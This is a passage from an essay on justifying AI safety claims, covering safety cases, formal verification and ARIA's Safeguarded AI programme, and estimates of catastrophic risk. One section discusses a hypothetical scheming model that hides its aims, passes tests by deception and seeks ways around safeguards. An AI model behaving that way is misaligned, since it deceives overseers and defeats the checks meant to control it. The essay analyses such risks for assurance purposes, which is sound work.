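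Rushby cites the Nimrod safety case as a sign that reviewers may not be able to cope with such large documents. He proposes having computers check the logic so that people can spend their time checking whether the premises are true. That would help with a long argument, but it would not have corrected the assumption that the aircraft was safe, because this was a factual error rather than a logical one.

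Searching for defeaters is a better answer, provided that the people searching want to find some. A developer who has already decided to release her system may list only the doubts she can easily dismiss. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the case. They also suggest investigating early the doubts most likely to prove correct, so that the team finds a fatal problem before it spends months on minor ones. Even so, a list of defeaters can become a formality as easily as a list of hazards can, if the developer would not delay or change the system in response to an unwelcome finding.

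### Whether AI developers can make a strong enough case

Testing without failures can rarely establish that a risk is very low unless there are other reasons for confidence. In conventional engineering, those reasons come largely from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, its hazards and how the developer has dealt with them. Nobody understands a large language model that completely. Rushby observes that assurance depends on being able to enumerate what might happen, and that systems built by machine learning are a challenge because their internal structure is opaque.

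The problem is most severe if a model might be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who control it while appearing to cooperate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that her model is scheming and wants to reduce that to 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues use as an example limit on catastrophic risk. The odds of scheming have to fall from 1:4 to 1:999, so she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 in favour of safety. Three independent results, each five times as probable if the model is not scheming, would give a ratio of only 125, so she would need four.

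Such results may be hard to find. A scheming model would try to pass the tests, so it might be almost as likely to pass as a harmless one. If a single deception would be enough to pass all four tests, the results are also not independent. The developer may therefore be unable to make a strong case even if her model is harmless. If the model has an 80% chance of being safe, her chance of showing that it is safe may be lower.

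Her task is easier if she can also argue that the model could do little damage even if it were scheming. If her safeguards would prevent a catastrophe nine times out of ten, she can meet the same limit by reducing the probability of scheming to 1%. That takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, so she needs two of the results instead of four. But she then has to justify the claim that the safeguards would work that often when the model is looking for ways around them.

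If she still can't get her estimate down to the limit, she can report the probability her evidence supports. A well-supported estimate of 3% is more useful to a regulator than a safety case that arrives at 0.1% from premises nobody believes.

### When to make the argument

A developer who writes her safety case just before release can do little with what she learns from it. If she discovers then that she cannot tell whether her model behaves differently during tests, she has to either retrain it at great expense or argue the problem away, and she will be tempted to do the latter. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that developers of conventional systems build the system and the argument together, so they can still change the design when they find a gap in the argument.

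The argument can also go out of date after release, when users find new ways to use a model or attackers acquire new tools. Rushby proposes that when a system's behaviour is hard to predict, developers should collect and evaluate some of the evidence while it is running. The imaginary developer's plan to monitor for novel cyberattacks is an example.

Barrett and colleagues identify a difficulty with such plans. If there is some doubt about whether monitoring would detect a novel attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk this doubt creates. She would then have to estimate the likelihood and severity of attacks that nobody can yet describe, but she chose monitoring because she could not do that. Barrett and colleagues suggest that she might instead put more weight on resilience, by arguing that the damage would stay within limits even if an attack took a form she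 had not foreseen.

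## What a mathematical proof of safety guarantees

The premises of a safety case are only plausible, even if every step of its argument is deductive. Formal verification can replace some of those premises with theorems by proving that a program, or a mathematical model of a system, meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

Suppose a hospital pump must never deliver more than 5 millilitres of a drug an hour. If the requested rate is 5 or less, the pump's program sends that number to the motor. Otherwise, it sends 5. The number sent is at most 5 in both cases, so the program meets its specification for every possible request. Testing could show this only for the requests tried, even if there were a million of them. The proof avoids Hume's problem of induction because it relies on what the program's instructions imply, not on how the pump has behaved in the past.

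The pump could still kill someone if the motor ran faster than the program specifies, or if a nurse loaded a drug of twice the usual strength. The proof would remain valid, because it covers only the number that the program sends to the motor.

The specification might also be wrong, since 5 millilitres an hour could be too much for a child. The manufacturer could prove that the limit follows from a broader rule, such as a maximum dose per kilogram of body weight, but someone would then have to decide whether that rule is right. No proof can show that a specification is right, because people eventually have to compare what they wrote with what they want.

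Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as justifying the claim that a system meets its specification. Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

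*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of powerful AI systems to provide guarantees of this kind. It argues that tests alone are not enough. For example, ChatGPT went through months of testing, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's proposal consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

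The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and the proof assumes that this description is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, with black-box simulators near the bottom and models proved to agree with the laws of physics near the top. Even a model with such a proof needs facts that the laws of physics don't supply. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn by observation.

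The world model should also include every future effect that matters to the specification, but no proof can establish that it does, just as no proof can establish that a list of hazards is complete. Human behaviour is especially hard to model. A developer can describe a set of things a pedestrian might do, rather than predict which one will happen, and prove that the system is safe for all of them. She then has to assume only that the set includes what the pedestrian actually does.

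The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. This is feasible for narrow requirements, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a machine without the correct credentials. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer might substitute something easier to measure, but an AI system that optimises for that measure may find cases where it no longer reflects harm. The proof shows that the system satisfies the specification, but people have to judge whether the specification captures what they mean by "safe".

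The verifier produces the guarantee, which may be a proof that the system always meets the specification or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not. A simple program can check each step of the proof, so the proof can be too long for anyone to read and can come from an untrustworthy AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People still have to trust the checker, its axioms and the computer that runs it. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, that outsiders need good reason to think the proof is about the system in front of them.

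### A valid proof about an unsafe car

Suppose the specification for a self-driving car says that it must never hit a stationary obstacle. According to the world model, the sensors detect every obstacle at 40 metres, the brakes engage half a second later, and braking then reduces the speed by 8 metres per second every second. The car's controller keeps the speed to at most 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At a speed of v and a deceleration of a,

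stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/2a

At top speed the car travels 10 + 25 = 35 metres before stopping, and at lower speeds it travels less. So it always stops at least 5 metres short of the obstacle, which proves that it meets the specification.

The world model leaves out ice. If ice cuts the deceleration from 8 to 2 m/s², the stopping distance at top speed is 10 + 100 = 110 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, because it shows only that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle if the brakes work as the model assumes.

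A developer who thinks of ice can demand a proof that covers every deceleration from 2 to 8. She would then have to lower the speed limit to about 42 km/h, even on dry roads. Alternatively, she could fit a sensor that slows the car only when the road is icy, but she would then have to trust the sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend that developers monitor a running system for signs that the world model is wrong and have a backup controller ready. Neither the lower speed limit nor the sensor protects a child who runs into the road 10 metres ahead, because the specification covers only stationary obstacles.

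Such omissions happen in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### What the proof adds

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the car example, a road engineer who knows nothing about the controller can look at the figure for deceleration and ask whether it holds on ice. A developer who instead tested the car for a million kilometres in a warm city would have made the same assumption without writing it down. Ammann similarly says that as proofs cover more, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully.

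This is a strong argument when the assumptions are few and readable, like the three figures in the car's world model. It is weaker when the world model is a huge program learned from data, because nobody can read its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may sometimes have to choose between a model they can understand and one that predicts accurately.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prove such a system safe. But the system needs an accurate model only of the plan it chooses, whereas the proof has to cover everything the system might do.

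The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of a model error at each step, ε, is one in a million, the probability of avoiding an accident is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only about 37% over a million. These are lower limits, since a model error may not cause an accident. The proof does not give ε, so the developer has to estimate it from other evidence.

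By the proportional standard, the proof can make the developer much more confident that the car is safe, even though the evidence does not entail it, as with a deductive safety case. Suppose she is 95% confident that the world model and specification are adequate, and was 90% confident before the proof that the controller would meet the specification in that model. If these are independent, the proof raises her confidence that both are true from about 86% to almost 95%. Further proofs about the controller cannot raise it above 95%, so she should now spend her time looking for what the model leaves out.

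Engineering history suggests that calculations based on imperfect models can be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers still have to make assumptions about loads and materials.

A proof also helps people who do not trust one another, because a regulator or a rival government can check it and take the developer's word only for its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries were more willing to ratify because they could verify one another's compliance.

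### Whether some safe behaviour is impossible to prove safe

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The argument uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

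Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the safety policy as one string, x. He writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) for the complexity of x. He then considers any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. He shows that when n is large enough, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

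To see why, suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could go through all possible proofs until it found this one, and then print the x in that proof. The program might be 10,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to specify n, so the complexity of x would be at most about 10,020 bits, although the system had proved that it was more than a million.

The theorem is correct, but the combined statement is unprovable because of its claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Adding another claim, about safety or anything else, leaves the combined statement unprovable. The theorem therefore does not show that the system cannot prove P(x) by itself.

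Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given level of complexity. This is false for policies that a computer can check directly. If a policy limits a car's commanded speed to 20 metres per second, the verifier can read the speed from x and compare it with 20. The rest of x could contain a million random bits from a camera without making the comparison any harder.

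Other policies are harder to verify. If a verifier proves only true statements, there will be some programs that never crash but that it cannot prove will never crash. This follows from results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. But developers do not have to verify every possible program. They can write programs that are easier to verify, and refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets the specification. They would reject some safe programs, but would not accept one that violated the specification as long as the stated assumptions held.

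Hasan recommends attaching to each output a proof that it complies with the policy. This is sensible, but it would not avoid the limit he claims to have found. If a proof system contains no proof that an output complies, there is nothing to attach. A stronger proof system might contain one, but people would then need a reason to trust that system. Still, the result does not rule out guaranteed safe AI, for which an incomplete world model is a more serious problem.

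### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Its backers hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its safety.

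In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help.

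Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the new direction in May 2026 and gave two reasons for it. AI was advancing faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training AI systems to developing verification tools. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Neither of Ammann's reasons implies that the mathematics failed, but the programme has not shown that a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would work.

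The new focus is cybersecurity, where the problem is urgent and unusually well suited to proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, points out that anyone attacking a computer over a network has to make its code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If developers can specify all the acceptable behaviour and prove that the code keeps to it, such an attacker has no flaw to exploit. This argument does not cover attackers who trick employees, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical side effects of the hardware. ARIA cites estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or a compromised supplier account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

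Verified software has held up well in practice. In HACMS, an American military research programme, it withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA hopes that AI will greatly reduce this labour. In one benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another.

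ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Under the plan in the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent team spends one week trying to break it. ARIA wants these attacks because the specification may be incomplete, the developers may have overlooked a way to attack the component, or the underlying hardware and software may not work as the proof assumes. If the attackers break a component that has a valid proof, its developers can find out which of these problems was responsible and correct it before the next cycle.

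## What would justify an estimate of a catastrophic risk

A proof about a car's controller doesn't show how likely its world model is to be wrong. A risk calculation has the same weakness, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, but arguments that seem sound contain mistakes far more often than once in a billion.

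### Allowing for a flawed argument

Let X be the claim that the catastrophe happens and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe could happen with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The probability that A and X are both true is P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, times P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if it is. Treating the other case in the same way gives

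P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would be almost the same if the report's figure were zero.

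The same allowance makes almost no difference to a stated risk of 10%, but it lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 95% chance of destroying humanity. A reader who thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should have a credence of about 59% (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4).

P(X|not A) is the hardest part to estimate. If an argument for safety fails, the reader returns to what she would have believed without it, which may still be that the danger is small. Ord and colleagues point out that people can justify very low probabilities for lotteries, and the formula explains why. Suppose a ticket's chance of winning is calculated to be one in ten million. The calculation could be wrong because someone has rigged the draw, but a cheat is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the chance is still about one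 in ten million.

Ord and colleagues estimate P(not A) from how often scientists make mistakes. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These rates are only a rough guide to how often safety reports are wrong. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many statistical mistakes do not affect a paper's conclusion, but a paper can also be wrong for years without anyone retracting it.

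It helps to assess an estimate's theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations separately. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory was inadequate, since nobody yet knew about radioactivity. If a report's theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, its model 99% likely to be adequate given the theory, and its calculations 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole argument has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model.

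A second, independent argument can reduce the remaining risk. If it also gives a figure of one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. The risk of a catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, which adds one in a billion, so the total risk is about two in a billion. As with safety cases, a mistake common to both arguments would undo much of this reduction.

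Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be flawed. Even if it had only a 10% chance of being right, a reader should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Particle accelerators make beams of particles collide at almost the speed of light. Some people have feared that these collisions could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists used the rate at which cosmic rays, fast particles from space, collide naturally to calculate that the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was below two in a billion per year of operation.

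The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The risk from a flawed argument would then exceed two in a billion unless the chance of a disaster given an error was below one in a million.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on long survival under cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see such a record even if disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom filled the gap by considering when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A mistake in a safety argument is therefore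 a reason to reassess the risk, but it need not mean that the risk is higher than people thought.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, that it could make a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the case for the collider's safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory building the LHC, replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published in 2008.

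Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments. Several physical theories predict that small black holes would evaporate. If this is wrong, cosmic rays should have made stable black holes too, and any that kept an electric charge should have become trapped in the Earth, which has survived. The collider could therefore pose a danger of its own only if its black holes did not evaporate but lost their charge quickly, and current physics suggests that no black hole would behave like this. If that is also wrong, such black holes would either grow too slowly to be dangerous, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

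Each argument applies if the one before it fails, and Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any single argument. They still don't think it should settle the question. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

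A physicist could try to justify an estimate below 0.15%. Even if every part of the safety argument fails, the collider can't cause a disaster unless it makes black holes, which requires extra dimensions of the right kind. That might lower the figure enough, but she would have to say how probable she thinks such dimensions are. The collider's record so far adds little evidence of safety, because in one scenario that Giddings and Mangano examined, a black hole would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

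### How a court could review the argument

If someone asks a court to stop a physics experiment because it might cause a catastrophe, the judge cannot check the physics herself, and most of the people who could check it are connected to the experiment. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety worked in CERN's theory division.

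Johnson also describes how the physicists' claims became stronger as others repeated them. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee called the group's report "proof". CERN's chief science officer told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, a claim that nobody could have justified under the flawed-argument formula.

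Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety assessment. They can ask what the assessors stand to lose, how their organisation works and how many judgement calls their argument requires, since bias can more easily affect a long chain of assumptions than simple arithmetic. They can also compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent", but she wrote of the 2008 financial crisis that experts had ignored unlikely events and that any risk assessment might rest on wrong assumptions.

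Evidence like this helps a judge estimate P(A) without knowing any physics, but it doesn't help her estimate P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the physicists are wrong. Johnson uses error rates of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 as a guide to the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken, and treats that chance as most of the upper bound on the risk. The true risk could be close to that bound only if a mistake made disaster almost certain. So the judge still needs evidence about P(X|not A), perhaps from physicists with no stake in the collider.

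### Whether AI extinction estimates have any grounds

The physicists could at least start from well-tested theories and observations of stars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that people who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI have nothing comparable.

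One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers use both methods for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. No such theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess.

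Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the use of these guesses in public policy. A government that stops companies from publishing the weights of AI models restricts people who would have used them, and it owes those people reasons they can examine, not a number without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy is weak evidence for her estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, because a good record on elections is little guide to accuracy about AI and ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred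 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

These figures are so large because only 1% of the questions are about events with a probability below 1%. A test that concentrated on rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 300 unrelated questions, and one gives each event a probability of one in a million while the other gives each 1%. If none of the events happens, the second forecaster has done badly, because her estimates implied only about a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300). Such a test could in principle detect exaggeration, but someone who is accurate about 300 rare events in engineering or politics may still be wrong about AI.

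Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and turns out to be wrong. These are reasons to discount the estimates, but they aren't enough to work out by how much.

### The Popperian objection

A more radical objection is that an unprecedented event has no meaningful probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, calls this view frequentist or "Popperian", after the philosopher Karl Popper. To a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, and humanity can go extinct only once. Popper held that scientific claims must be open to refutation, but neither extinction nor survival would refute a forecast of a 10% chance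 of extinction. He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow, and the danger from AI depends on what people will discover.

This is a good objection to presenting a 10% risk of extinction as a measured fact, like the half-life of an isotope. It has less force against someone who is only reporting her credence. A single forecast cannot be refuted, but we can show that a forecaster is unreliable if events she gives a 10% chance happen half the time. The objection also applies to reassurances, because someone who thinks extinction has no meaningful probability cannot call it improbable.

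*Unprecedented Catastrophes* argues that the evidence so far cannot bring people with different starting points to agree. Optimists expect another year without a catastrophe, but so do pessimists who think the danger will begin only when AI becomes more capable. The likelihood ratio for such a year is then about 1, so neither group should change its mind. The two groups may even react in opposite ways to the same news. If a model finds many unknown flaws in software, pessimists may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, while optimists may conclude that governments will now recognize the danger in time.

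The essay's claim that a thousand safe years would not settle the matter is too strong. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the probability of even 50 safe years in a row would be only about 0.5%. But the essay's argument does apply to pessimists who expect the danger to come suddenly, after years in which nothing seems wrong.

### Why decisions need some estimate

A government that refuses to use any probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Under the rule for precautions, a restriction that costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe is worth imposing only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that follows this rule and rejects the restriction is assuming that it would lower the probability by less than that, even if nobody has written down a number.

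Writing the number down also has advantages. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger compares forecasts of catastrophe with surveys of expected inflation, which forecasters have answered since the 1960s. If people are going to argue about these risks anyway, a regular record lets everyone see how opinions change.

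Needing an estimate does not make any particular estimate reliable, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still demand reasons from whoever supplies the number. But the decision may not require a precise estimate. In the example, the government only needs to know whether the reduction is above or below 0.1 percentage points.

### What forecasting tournaments have found

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as the best exercise of its kind but stress how widely the estimates varied. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

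The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, now also runs a continuing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

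| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepts both figures for 2100 should put the risk at 3.6% if she gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance, or at 6% if she gives each a 50% chance.

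Experts and superforecasters are closer together on smaller disasters. The median expert gives a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gives 70%, and the median member of the public gives 35%. These answers are not directly comparable with the 2022 extinction figures, so they do not show that experts and superforecasters have come to agree about the largest risks.

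Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen fuel and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change, though the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

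Participants' accuracy so far helps us judge their forecasts of next year's AI systems, but it can't yet show whose estimate of extinction is better. The experts gave higher estimates of extinction and were less wrong about AI progress. But among participants, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate they had been so far and how dangerous they thought the future would be.

Some of the disagreement is about arguments rather than facts. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. In the flawed-argument formula, the sceptics seem to give such arguments a lower P(A). If so, the two groups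 could make progress by identifying which steps are most likely to be wrong.

### Ranges of probability

A person with little evidence may be unable to defend any single number. She can instead report a range that includes every probability her evidence allows, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. She updates the range on new evidence by applying Bayes' theorem to every probability in it. If she starts with 0.1% to 10% and then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, her new range is about 0.5% to 36%.

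A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the risk of a disaster and cost a hundredth as much as the disaster, so it is worth taking if the risk exceeds 1%. A decision-maker whose range is 2% to 20% should take the precaution, and one whose range is 0.01% to 0.5% should not. If the range is 0.5% to 36%, the evidence doesn't settle whether to take it. The decision-maker can then look for more evidence, or be cautious because the effects of delay might be irreversible, but should say that this is a choice about caution and not a finding about the risk.

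The spread of expert opinion can be narrower or wider than the range the evidence justifies. Experts who have all read the same few articles may agree closely even though the evidence is weak, and one badly informed expert can make the spread much wider.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn recommends separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is 1/6, the chance of rolling the star we have seen. The two blank sides rule out a star in 2/6 of cases, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between them comes from the three sides we have not seen. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

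Lohn asks experts to divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the certainty that it will happen, and Plausibility is that certainty plus ignorance. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, but it is unclear what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the experts mean that they don't know, neither has evidence against a catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 100%. The chance that neither expert's evidence for a catastrophe holds up is 68% (0.85 × 0.8), so its Belief is 32%.

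The result is very different if they mean they are certain there will be no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 3% for agreement that there will be one (0.15 × 0.2), 68% for agreement that there won't, and 29% for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both about 4% (0.03/0.71). Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

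| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. A policymaker who heard only those answers would not know which of these situations she was in.

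Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and Lohn recommends a different method when they have read the same material. He also acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that he has concussion, and each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule treats the tumour as certain because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

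Converting these measures back to a single probability also requires a choice. Lohn divides the certainty that a catastrophe will happen by the sum of the certainties for and against it. An expert who assigns 0.1% to a catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and 99.6% to ignorance would get a probability of 25%. Splitting her ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give almost 50%. Neither probability is very informative when the expert knows so little.

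Lohn's practical advice, which does not depend on these rules, is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. An answer of "25%, but I have almost no evidence either way" is a good reason to fund research, but not to treat the 25% as a measurement of the risk.

### What an estimate should include

Under the proportional standard, confidence in an estimate should match the strength of its grounds, and others can check this only if they can see those grounds. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the risk that her new AI model will help someone start an epidemic.

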